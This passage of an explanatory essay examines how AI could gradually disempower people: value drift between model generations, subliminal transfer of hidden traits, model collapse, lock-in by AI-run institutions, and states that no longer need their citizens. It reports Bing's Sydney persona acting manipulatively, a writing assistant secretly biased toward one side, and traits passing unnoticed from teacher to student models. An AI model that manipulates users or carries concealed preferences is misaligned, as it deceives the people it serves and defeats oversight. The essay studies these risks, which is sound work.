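Something less drastic than a world government might be enough. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and to restrict trade in them with countries that stayed out. AI would be harder to police, because inspectors can test a refrigerator for banned gases much more easily than they can tell whether a company is becoming less concerned about people.

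### Errors in passing values on

Values can also drift if new systems learn their predecessors' priorities imperfectly. When the two kinds of company are equally common, selection lowers their average spending on human concerns by about 0.011 percentage points per generation. If learning errors made every new system spend 0.1 points less than its predecessor, they would lower spending nine times as much as selection does.

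Bostrom notes that error-correcting codes and repeated checks could make simple copying errors by computers negligible. But a new model is rarely a copy of the old one, and developers usually make changes on purpose. Bostrom adds that combining parts from different minds, or just letting a mind learn, can produce traits that nobody predicted.

How much errors add up depends on their direction. Suppose each generation's honesty differs from its predecessor's by one point. If the errors are random, they partly cancel, and after 100 generations the typical gap from the original is 10 points. If every error is downwards, the gap is 100 points. Even then, if developers compare each model with the original standard and correct a fifth of the gap before the next error, the gap never exceeds five points. Some error in each generation is therefore tolerable if a standard outside the chain of models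 stays fixed and developers keep checking and correcting against it.

### Traits that pass between models

Developers can't always see what a model inherits. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it produce unrelated material like lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student often acquired the trait anyway.

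van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with other models and traits. A model called Qwen named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06% of answers after training on ordinary number lists. After training on lists from a teacher that favoured Trump, it named him in about 78%. When they examined the lists from an animal experiment, a statistical classifier could hardly distinguish a biased teacher's numbers from an ordinary model's. The effect was weaker in a second model, Gemma, and almost absent in a third, Ministral. It also reversed for some traits, and Qwen named dogs less often after learning from a teacher that loved dogs.

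The effect may depend on how engineers train the student. Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to the model and leaves the model itself unchanged. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the hidden trait disappeared when they retrained the whole model. The trait also depended on context. With one size of addition, Qwen mentioned wolves in 50% of answers when it had the same standing instructions as in training, but in 13% without them, close to its original 9%. However, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports hidden transfer in all eight new kinds of task tested, also with LoRA and a Qwen model.

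In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tracked a preference for owls through ten generations of models. They first trained a copy of Qwen to name the owl when asked to choose an animal. Each generation was then a fresh copy of the original Qwen, trained only on number lists written by the model before it. The share of answers mentioning owls fell from 100% in the owl-trained copy to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The original Qwen never mentioned owls in 300 answers. When the researchers removed the standing instructions, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but its internal activity still showed a trace of the preference, so a developer who tested only its answers could have concluded that the preference was gone. The rate of decline may not be typical, because the researchers followed only three chains of models and chose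 two of them because their teacher models produced plenty of usable data.

A trait could also grow stronger with each generation. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested this with seven traits, including flattery, superstition and contempt for humanity, by repeatedly training models on their own output. The traits usually held steady or faded. Only 12 of the 270 trials in which models learned from documents showed clear growth. Growing traits generally made the models less coherent, and one superstitious model ended up answering almost entirely in lucky emojis.

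The exception was a method that trains a model to prefer some answers to others. Traits reliably grew when Roe and colleagues kept updating the same model to prefer its own recent answers to the original model's, but mostly stopped growing when they restarted from the original model each time. A company that repeatedly updates one chatbot on its users' ratings is closer to the first setup, if users come to prefer whatever the chatbot already does.

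These experiments involve small models and mostly trivial traits, so they can't show how long something like a concern for human welfare would last. They do suggest that unwanted traits can pass on unnoticed and that good ones can get lost. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) tested eight ways of making a model less reliant on misleading patterns, and found that student models often relied on those patterns more than their teachers did. Inheritance also depends on the form of the training data. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), a hidden rule for refusing requests passed on only weakly when students learned from the teacher's text, and much more strongly when they also learned the probability the teacher gave to each possible next word. Developers who want a value to last would therefore do well to teach it again and test for it in every generation.

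### The loss of rare views

Models can also lose variety. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to "model collapse", the decline of models trained on other models' output. *Context Collapse* (2026) distinguishes an early stage, when a model forgets unusual cases, from a late one, when its outputs are all much the same.

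Rare views disappear first because a sample is more likely to miss them. Suppose one document in 1,000 expresses the outlook of a small religious community. If a model writes 1,000 documents for its successor, each with the same one-in-1,000 chance of expressing that outlook, there is a 37% chance that none of them does (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and the successor then can't learn it from that material. With 10,000 documents the chance falls below one in 20,000, but a sample of any size can still miss a view that is rare enough.

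Keeping the original human text helps more. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models no longer collapsed when researchers kept the human text and added machine-written text to it. *Context Collapse* cites a theoretical result that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. The two findings are compatible, because a model can stop improving without losing what it already knew. Models also decline at different rates without human text. In *Break Step* (2026), five of eight models drifted slowly when they trained on their own output, and the other three lost coherence within three generations.

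A model can misrepresent a population's values even if no individual seems to change. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), models played people with values taken from an international survey and talked to one another. By the stricter of two measures, only 1.9% of GPT-4o's characters and 6.4% of Gemma's drifted from the position they first took. Yet the overall mix of values no longer matched the survey, and some rare combinations became common.

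Human writing is changing too, which makes it harder to use as a fixed standard to prevent drift. *Future of AI Models* (2025) cites an estimate by Ahrefs, a company that sells web-marketing tools, that 74% of new web pages contain some AI-generated material. That figure includes pages where AI wrote only a sentence or two, but developers who collect "human" text from the web today will still pick up some text that their own models wrote.

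### Human culture when machines help to carry it

People's own values might also drift. Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a collection of ideas and customs that compete to spread. Until now, they have all needed people to spread them. Recipes and ways of settling disputes spread partly because they helped the communities that adopted them. Harmful ideas could spread too, but an idea that destroyed its followers usually disappeared with them. The Shakers, a Christian movement that forbade its members to have children, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now has only a handful.

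Ideas have depended on people to spread them, but this never gave people strong protection from harmful ones. Foot-binding crippled Chinese women for centuries without destroying the communities that practised it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the protection is imperfect and claim only that it ruled out the worst extremes. If machines can write, recommend and discuss ideas, even that limit may disappear, because a creed could keep spreading after it had ruined its human followers. Ideas that are easy for AI to process and repeat would also gain an advantage.

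A pattern of behavior can spread between AI models without anyone planning it. In an early example from 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and manipulative personality called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of other companies' models. A few lines of prompting could then make one of Meta's models behave like Sydney, though this did little harm.

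AI could also produce new kinds of manipulation faster than people learn to recognise them. People took many years to learn to distrust spam emails. Culture made by people might still flourish without having much influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which have new tools and wider audiences for their art but remain marginal in the countries around them.

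Ideas that circulate only among machines needn't affect people's values, since people can ignore them. These ideas matter more if the same machines also teach children or run companies. Several studies have tested whether AI already influences what people write, say and think.

**Language.** Dmitry Kobak and colleagues (2025) examined over 15 million biomedical abstracts and found that words such as "delves" appeared more often in 2024 than earlier trends predicted. From this surplus, they concluded that AI had helped to write at least 13.5% of that year's abstracts. Speech may be changing too. In transcripts of about 280,000 academic talks on YouTube, Hiromu Yakura and colleagues (2024) found that speakers used some of the words that ChatGPT uses unusually often up to about 50% more after its release, though some speakers may have been reading from scripts it wrote. The spread of words like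 "delve" is weak evidence about anyone's values, but it shows how quickly one product can affect many people.

Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an AI writing assistant that secretly favoured one side. These people were about twice as likely to argue for that side as people who wrote alone, and their own opinions had moved towards it afterwards. AI can also correct false beliefs. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) had 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot. Their belief weakened by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

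Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories and gave some of them plot ideas from AI. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with. But these stories were also roughly 10% more similar to one another, so readers as a group got less variety.

These experiments show that AI can influence people, but most lasted minutes and none followed a society for years. Books and television also changed how people spoke and thought, but millions of people can now talk privately to the same AI model. That could make their opinions more alike, or push them further apart if the model mostly agrees with each user.

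### Values that never change

Some researchers worry about the opposite outcome, lock-in, in which one set of values becomes impossible to change. *What is lock-in?* collects several definitions, including one under which a feature of the world is locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI would make extreme lock-in technically possible. Governments and religions have changed because their leaders died, foreigners conquered them, their members rebelled or new technology favoured new values. An institution run by AI could remove many of these causes. Its AI staff would not age and, if loyal, would not rebel. It could store its goals in many places, compare the copies and repair any that had changed. It could also keep AI systems that knew in detail what its founders wanted and consult them about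 new situations. If it had no serious rivals, no outsider could overthrow it. In their summary of the paper, they conclude that such an institution could pursue almost any goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

A text's meaning can change even when its wording is preserved. The United States Constitution has banned "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791, but the Supreme Court didn't decide until 2005 that this forbids executing people for crimes they committed as children. Finnveden and colleagues would answer that an institution can also preserve the AI that interprets the text. Present models are poorly suited to this because their finer preferences change with the task. But a system that could prevent drift for a century might also be able to prevent change for much longer, because both depend on comparing each generation with a fixed original.

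Holden Karnofsky is less sure about lock-in. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he listed it among the weakest parts of his case that this may be the most important century in history, and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues provide a much fuller argument, but nobody can test a prediction about millions of years. Even a few centuries of lock-in would be bad for anyone living under the wrong values.

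### How much change to want

Kulveit and colleagues note that many past cultures would have found the modern Western idea of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. If someone had locked in the prevailing values of 1700, slavery would still be legal and heresy might still be a crime. People today probably have moral blind spots too, so making their values permanent would be unwise.

But the values that win a competition aren't necessarily better. Bostrom observes that a plague that killed every mammal would have proved itself fitter than mammals, but that wouldn't make the result good. How values change also matters. Slavery became unacceptable partly because former slaves described it, and their readers could check the facts and argue about what followed from them. In the example of the two kinds of company, by contrast, spending on people falls without anyone giving a reason why people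 should matter less.

One way to allow the better kind of change is to fix a few principles and a fair procedure for revising everything else. Under Germany's constitution, for example, two-thirds majorities in both chambers of parliament can amend most provisions, but no majority can abolish the protection of human dignity. Bostrom similarly thinks that a singleton could permit much experimentation, because it could step in later if something went badly wrong. He warns that a society trying to prevent every dangerous variant from arising might have to ban so much experimentation and reorganisation that it became a "fossilized world".

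Human societies also change because older people die and their children disagree with them. AI systems don't have to be replaced, so institutions that rely on them might need a deliberate way to change. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson proposed that every constitution should expire after 19 years, so that one generation could not bind the next. The written principles that guide AI systems could also expire unless people voted to renew them. The vote would be a real check only if people could discuss the principles without relying on the same AI systems for all their information and arguments.

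## Governments that no longer depend on their citizens

A vote on the principles that guide AI, or on anything else, has force only if the government accepts the result. Governments have had practical reasons to accept it, because they can't collect taxes, fight wars or run offices without many people's cooperation. If AI took over this work, citizens might keep the vote while governments lost much of their reason to accept the result.

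### What states have needed people for

Money is the oldest reason governments have needed their citizens. Charles I of England ruled without Parliament for eleven years, then recalled it in 1640 because he couldn't pay for a war against the Scots. A government funded by taxes also gains from keeping its people healthy, educated and willing to pay. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even authoritarian governments have had to invest in schools, and they count this among the reasons South Korea and Taiwan became democracies about two generations later.

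States have also needed soldiers. Britain gave the vote to almost all adult men in 1918, when it was hard to refuse men who had fought in the First World War. Soldiers can also disobey. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

Unarmed officials and workers can stop a government. In March 1920 rebel troops seized Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike shut down the railways and the gas supply. Kapp gave up after four days.

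AI could weaken all of these checks. Suppose a ruler can count on only one soldier in 50 to fire on a crowd. An army of 100,000 is useless to him for that purpose, because only 2,000 would obey. But 2,000 loyal people might be enough to supervise an automated force as strong as the whole army. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance could help a government predict protests and stop them before they grow.

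Kulveit and colleagues expect that replacing officials with AI would reduce petty corruption and make public services more efficient. But an official who thinks a rule is cruel can apply it slowly or look for an exception, while a program applies it every time. Elections could continue as before while politicians relied on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares this future to life in an oil state. Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in revenue and can threaten the organisations' hold on power by voting or rebelling. A "rentier state", which lives mainly on payments for a natural resource, needs its people's work less and so has less reason to invest in them. A state that lived on revenue from AI would be in a similar position.

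Suppose a country taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%, and wages make up 60% of national income and profits the rest. For every 100 units of income, the government collects 18 from wages and 8 from profits, so wages supply 69% of its revenue. If wages fall to 10% of national income, it collects 3 from wages and 18 from profits. Its revenue drops only from 26 to 21, but wages now supply just 14% of it. The government can manage that shortfall, and it has much less fiscal reason to care whether people can work.

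Drago and Laine suggest watching government accounts for signs that states depend less on their citizens. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's public revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine also argue that even if parents still want human teachers, a government that gained nothing from educated workers would have less reason to pay for schools.

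Drago and Laine base their case on the view that material incentives shape societies in the long run. In an example they take from research on ancient warfare, bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots had the best weapons and dominated everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. For the past two centuries, the states that educated and freed their citizens have also tended to be the strongest, but Drago and Laine warn that this need not always hold. AI could give the advantage to states that neglect their people, and competition could force others to follow.

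Pensioners are an awkward case for this theory. They do little paid work and no fighting, yet Italy spends about 16% of its GDP on public pensions. This may be because they vote and because many people think a decent country supports its old. Drago and Laine could reply that today's workers support pensions partly because they expect to retire themselves, and that governments still need those workers. Both explanations fit the facts, so pensions don't show what would happen if governments needed hardly anyone.

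### What oil has done to democracy

Richer countries are usually more democratic, but many oil-rich ones are not. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested whether oil was the cause, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were more authoritarian, even outside the Middle East. Other mineral exports had a similar effect, but exports of farm goods and other commodities did not.

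Ross tested three explanations and found some support for each. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, which makes people less likely to demand a say in how the government spends the money. They can also pay for larger security forces. And oil can make a country rich without the changes in education and work that have often led people to demand democracy.

The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this finding in 2011. Most earlier studies compared oil countries with other countries, which can mislead if the oil countries were different to begin with. Saudi Arabia, for example, was already an absolute monarchy when it found oil in 1938. The data also usually began after a country had been exporting oil for years, so researchers couldn't see what it was like before.

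Haber and Menaldo therefore assembled records going back to 1800 and compared each country with its own past. One of their measures was the share of government revenue that came from oil, gas and minerals. If oil caused dictatorship, then as this share rose, a country should have become less democratic or missed out on democratic progress in its region. They found no such pattern over the long run, and some of their results linked a rising share to more democracy. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* describes similar findings by Thad Dunning for Latin America, where oil-rich countries have on average been more democratic than their neighbours, and dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies.

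In 2014 Ross and the economist Jørgen Juel Andersen re-examined Haber and Menaldo's data. They agreed that oil may have done little harm before the 1970s, but found that it had clearly hindered democracy since about 1980. They attribute the change to governments taking control of the industry in the 1970s, because foreign companies had kept most of the profits until then. Ross was defending his own earlier conclusion, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, the danger comes from money that reaches the government without passing through its citizens, so AI profits that stay with companies would have a different effect.

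Oil states also differ greatly in how well they treat people. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Each country had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s.

| Child deaths per 1,000 births | 1971 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 |
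| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 |

These figures contradict *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a proposal to tax the use of AI, which puts Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty. Eibl and Hertog attribute the contrast to the threat of revolt. Oman's rulers faced a serious rebellion in the south until the mid-1970s and had good reason to win people over. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people under AI, because a ruler with automated surveillance and cheap armed drones would have less to fear. Rulers who had bought off their people could also go back to repressing them.

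Norway is the best evidence that a government can receive a huge income from a resource and remain accountable. When it found oil in 1969, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with competent officials and an active press. It put much of the revenue into a public fund that was worth more than $300,000 per person when Drago and Laine wrote. They cite research by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic did not.

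Norway's example shows that good institutions can survive when a government has a large income from oil and gas rather than from its citizens. This is encouraging for today's democracies, though not for people in dictatorships. But the Norwegian government still depends on its citizens. Most of its revenue comes from other sources, including taxes on wages and spending, and Norwegians staff the ministries and the army. Its example therefore doesn't show whether good institutions would survive if the government no longer needed its citizens' taxes or work.

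### How AI differs from oil

Even the richest oil state has had to pay people to command platoons and assess benefit claims, and those people could refuse. AI might both supply the revenue and do the work, so evidence from oil states could understate the danger.

Oil money has let some rulers depend less on their citizens by hiring foreigners. Only about a tenth of the people living in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are citizens, and foreigners do most of the private-sector work. Bahrain has recruited many of its police from Pakistan and other countries. Citizens of Qatar and the Emirates are still among the best-off people in the world and receive generous benefits, though they have little say in government. This suggests that citizens can stay well off for decades after losing influence, at least where a small number of them share a great deal of money.

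Drago and Laine add that oil runs out or loses its value, which gives rulers a reason to educate people for other work. Saudi Arabia is trying to develop other industries and has loosened some of its restrictions on women. AI would keep improving, so a government that relied on income from it would never have to prepare for losing that income.

AI is less dangerous than oil in another way. An oilfield can't move, so a government can seize most of the profit. AI companies can record their profits in other countries and often need chips from abroad, so a government might find it hard to fund itself from AI without the companies' cooperation. That would make the government less independent, but it wouldn't give citizens back any influence, because ministers would have to please a few companies instead of millions of taxpayers.

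### The six-step argument

Government is only one part of the case that Kulveit and colleagues make. The evidence for its six steps varies a good deal.

| Step | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Economies, states and cultures broadly serve people, but nothing guarantees this | Strong |
| 2 | People keep them doing so on purpose, for example by voting and buying, and also because the systems need human work and thought | Strong that both matter, weak on how much |
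| 3 | If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken and results may drift from what people want | Partial, mainly from oil states |
| 4 | Where the systems already reward harm to people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively | Partial, from early cases such as flattering chatbots |
| 5 | The systems depend on one another, so a loss of influence in one can worsen the others | Strong that influence spreads, none on how far |
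| 6 | If the losses grow large enough, especially together, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may not survive | Conjecture |

The third step of the argument goes beyond past experience because it extends a pattern from countries that need their people somewhat less to countries that might hardly need them at all. This is reasonable, but laws and moral beliefs could restrain governments more than the argument implies.

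The sixth step goes furthest. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that handing decisions to AI doesn't by itself make the loss permanent, and that each link from one stage to the next needs its own evidence. Even if each step is likely, the chance that they are all true can be low. If the last four steps each had a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before, the chance that all four were true would be only 24%. These numbers are invented, but a 24% chance of an outcome nobody could reverse would still be an enormous risk.

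### How losses could spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies, the state and public opinion can influence one another for good or ill, although people usually expect the state to restrain companies and public opinion to restrain the state. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence both governments and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies also have money to spend on politics. In 2025 investors and an OpenAI executive helped to launch a political fund called Leading the Future, with more than $100 million to oppose strict regulation of AI. But Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

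Fixing one system can also make people rely more on another. If people lose their wages, the state can support them with a basic income. But millions of people would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes, and it could threaten to stop paying those who caused trouble. A state that protected people from manipulative AI content would gain more power over what they could read. Giving voters more direct control of the state could help, but would make it more vulnerable if AI had already changed what voters believed.

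Losses of influence over the economy and the state can feed each other and still level off. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy on some agreed scale, and each point lost in either system leads to the loss of half a point in the other. The losses level off at about 13 points in the economy and 7 in the state. If each point lost led to the loss of 0.9 of a point in the other system, they would level off at about 53 and 47, and at a full point or more they would never level off.

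Nobody has yet measured the strength of these links. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes one way they might work. AI systems that compete for attention make visible crises seem more urgent than slow problems, governments spend their staff and money on the crises, and officials lose the skills they would need to challenge the AI's advice. In Sahoo's simulation, people's ability to govern falls below the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with common safeguards. These estimates depend on the equations Sahoo chose, which could not be fitted to a real case because none exists.

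### People who fight back

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that such accounts leave out the most important social force, organised opposition. He says Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it, and describe a society that slides towards disaster with little resistance. Historically, people who lost work or status to new technology have often organised against it.

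In the numerical example, this would change the sign of one of the links. Suppose each point of influence lost in the economy makes voters angry enough to gain half a point over the state. If each point gained over the state recovers half a point in the economy, the original loss of 10 points shrinks to 8.

Jedlička also argues that people respond to what they think is happening. If a bank's customers believe it is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its accounts were sound. Workers might similarly blame AI for layoffs that had another cause, and act on that belief. If enough people believe a forecast that AI will take control, they could even stop it from coming true. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI, which could arrive long before any superhuman machine.

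Jedlička expects conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and those it has harmed. Some people may become attached to AI companions and defend them, while others resent a machine telling them what to do. Countries will probably differ too. He thinks the European Union's social protections could soften the effect of lost jobs, and that China's ruling party could control both AI and public debate about it more tightly than American politicians can.

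Jedlička's criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss protest and regulation, and think people can still change course. They argue that AI could make resistance less effective, which he doesn't refute. His main historical examples had mixed results. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, lost after the government sent in thousands of troops. The farm labourers who broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830 had more success, and the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the machines did not return on the old scale. In both cases, employers still needed workers, and the government needed soldiers to restore order.

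Jedlička accepts that the outcome of a conflict is hard to predict. A failed uprising can strengthen those in power for decades. He also thinks events could follow the gradual account for a long time before unrest interrupts them. His critique therefore gives good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but much less reason to expect citizens to win.

### The political response in 2026

There was plenty of the resistance that Jedlička describes in 2026. Employees of AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, new state laws took effect, and Texas paused approvals of data centres. In September, President Trump said that leading technology companies had signed an accord to police themselves, according to the Associated Press.

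Employees can sway their companies by signing letters because the companies still need them. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a military AI contract after thousands of its staff had signed a protest letter. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed, and he returned within days. Such pressure will carry less weight as AI does more of the research. Companies can also reverse their concessions, as Google did in 2025 when it dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons.

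State laws have more force because a company can't simply change its mind about them. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, but in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Voters and their representatives have therefore had an effect, though a federal government that wants fewer rules could still overrule them.

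The new laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing. They don't limit how much work a company gives to AI or require any government office to keep its human staff. The laws could help people notice a danger without making institutions any more dependent on people.

The pause in Texas is a more physical kind of control, because data centres need land, electricity and permission to build. Public authorities can withhold that permission without understanding how the AI works. This power could survive the loss of human jobs better than the power to strike. But a pause can end, and companies can build elsewhere. If residents object mainly to noise or electricity prices, a company could satisfy them without giving them any influence over what its AI does.

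The White House accord is weaker evidence that people are in control. It includes internal controls and outside auditors, which could be useful if the auditors are independent and publish what they find. But it is voluntary, and a company that breaks its promise faces no legal penalty under the accord. The companies helped decide what they would accept, and ordinary citizens had no direct say.

On balance, people influenced the course of AI in 2026, but only weakly. Their efforts and the laboratories' own pauses in training slowed some projects and produced more information, but the laboratories also handed more of their research to AI. Jedlička is right that the public doesn't stand by passively. But the governments that responded still needed voters, workers and taxpayers, so we can't infer from their response how governments would act once they no longer needed them.

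### Proposed remedies

Kulveit and colleagues would start by measuring human influence, so that people could notice a loss while they could still act. They suggest tracking the share of GDP that goes to AI, how many major company decisions AI makes, and how much money it spends without supervision. For governments, they suggest measuring how complex laws have become and how far courts, ministries and security forces rely on AI. These figures would help, but a court could employ as many judges as before and still copy its rulings from an AI. For an army or police force, a more useful measure might be how many people would have to obey an unlawful order for it to take effect.

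Governments could also reserve certain decisions for people. Kulveit and colleagues propose laws that require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict what AI can own or do in some areas. For example, a country could allow only human judges to send people to prison and require many human officers to approve the use of force against civilians. Such rules would preserve some of the protection that reluctant soldiers and officials provide now, but only if the judges and officers had the time and knowledge to disagree with the AI and a legal right to refuse.

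Sahoo goes further and would accept some inefficiency. Important government decisions would require human deliberation even if AI could make them faster, because people lose the ability to govern if they don't practise. Agencies that work on slow problems would have budgets that politicians couldn't divert during a crisis. Sahoo would also limit political spending by companies, to stop economic power from turning into political power. This last proposal directly addresses the fifth step of the argument, but the companies with the most to lose from it would also have the most money to oppose it.

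Other proposals would give people better tools. Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, better forecasts of a policy's effects, and AI delegates that argue for each person's interests. A delegate could read a 900-page bill overnight and tell a farmer which clause would cost her money. But if one company supplied the delegates for half the country, a small bias in its model could affect an election. People would need a choice of delegates and a way to check them without relying on the company that supplied them.

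Drago and Laine prefer to change the incentives. They want to protect society against AI disasters, partly because fear of disaster leads people to call for a few to control AI. They would also develop AI that makes workers more useful instead of replacing them, spread control of it widely, and strengthen democratic institutions. If this worked, governments would still need their people. But companies can often make more money by replacing a worker than by helping one, and AI that helps a worker today may provide the training data to replace her later.

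Every restriction also has drawbacks, and the greater they are, the more reason companies and governments have to get around it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries accept these drawbacks, the most powerful economies could be the ones where people have the least influence. They therefore see limits on AI mainly as a way to gain time, and call for research into how a whole society of people and machines could stay aligned with what people want. They believe people can still intervene, but admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

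## Whether it would be a loss if people were no longer needed

Preventing gradual disempowerment would be difficult and expensive, so it matters what people would lose by letting it happen. AI systems might run everything while people live long, pleasant lives in which nothing depends on them, or people might die out and leave the world to machines. Serious thinkers have defended both outcomes, but arguments for accepting a life of leisure don't also justify accepting extinction.

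### Losing work and losing the point of effort

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom asks what people would have left to do if they built superintelligence safely, governed it well and used its wealth wisely. As Hammerton (2024) explains in a review, Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In "shallow redundancy" people lose only their paid work, and they still have to exercise to stay fit or study to learn a language. In "deep redundancy" machines make even that effort unnecessary. Tiny robots could condition a woman's muscles while she slept, and an AI could edit her brain so that she woke up speaking Portuguese. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* adds that if an AI nanny could raise a child better, a father who insisted on doing it himself might be pleasing himself at the child's expense.

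Bostrom's remedy for shallow redundancy, which he considers the easier problem, is a leisure culture that would teach people to enjoy conversation, nature, sport and the arts. Hobbies are a weaker answer to deep redundancy. An article in The Independent about his ideas notes that brain implants might produce the satisfaction of a hobby without the person having to move.

Bostrom still thinks such a life could be very good. People could feel intense pleasure, understand music or mathematics more deeply than anyone does now, and do things for their own sake. AI could set them challenges that stretched their abilities, which he calls "artificial purpose". A few ordinary purposes would also survive because they depend on who does the task. For example, if a grandmother asks her grandson to tend her grave himself, a robot gardener can't fulfil her request for him.

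Whether this makes a life meaningful depends on what meaning requires. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that an important part of meaning is actually producing something of value, which people in deep utopia couldn't do. Bostrom answers that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough, and that people would have better opportunities for this than they have now. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't defend this theory of meaning against its rivals, or explain how much pleasure would make up for a lack of meaning. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* points out that technology could also produce the feeling of meaning, which would cure boredom, but that someone could have this feeling even while counting blades of grass.

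John Danaher, a philosopher and legal scholar, argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that jobs do people so much harm that society should hasten their end. He is more worried about automating the rest of life. In his summary of the book, IEET's *Automation and Utopia is Now Available*, he warns that this would undermine achievement, distract and manipulate people, and make the world harder to understand. His preferred answer is a "Virtual Utopia", in which people devote themselves largely to games.

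Games suit an automated world because players choose to face the obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. Millions of people still play chess, though computers have beaten the best players since 1997. But games can't replace every satisfaction of work. A retired nurse can enjoy mastering a difficult game as much as she once enjoyed mastering her job, but the game can't give her the satisfaction of knowing that a patient would have died without her.

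### Comfort, security and dignity

A comfortable life without influence would also be insecure, because people would depend on the goodwill of whatever provided for them. In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that people like us would stay rich, at peace and in control of such a world for long. He also thinks Bostrom's list of good things reflects the tastes of academics in rich Western countries. It offers little to people who care most about honour or about having as many descendants as possible.

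Some critics would call the life undignified even if people were always provided for. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. People in the care of a benevolent AI that they couldn't overrule would be in the same position. But Bostrom's utopians do control their AI, like a landowner who never works but can still dismiss the estate manager. Pettit's argument is therefore a strong objection to powerlessness, but it doesn't show that people need to be useful.

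The retired, the rich and children already live without anyone needing their work, though the evidence on how they fare is mixed. Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore (2018) found that American men's death rate rises by about 2% at 62, when many claim a state pension and stop working. But Hans Bloemen and colleagues (2017) found that Dutch male civil servants who took an offer of early retirement were less likely to die in the next five years. Social expectations also matter. Clemens Hetschko and colleagues (2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with life when they officially retired, even though they were already out of work. Unemployment might hurt much less in a society where nobody was expected to have a job.

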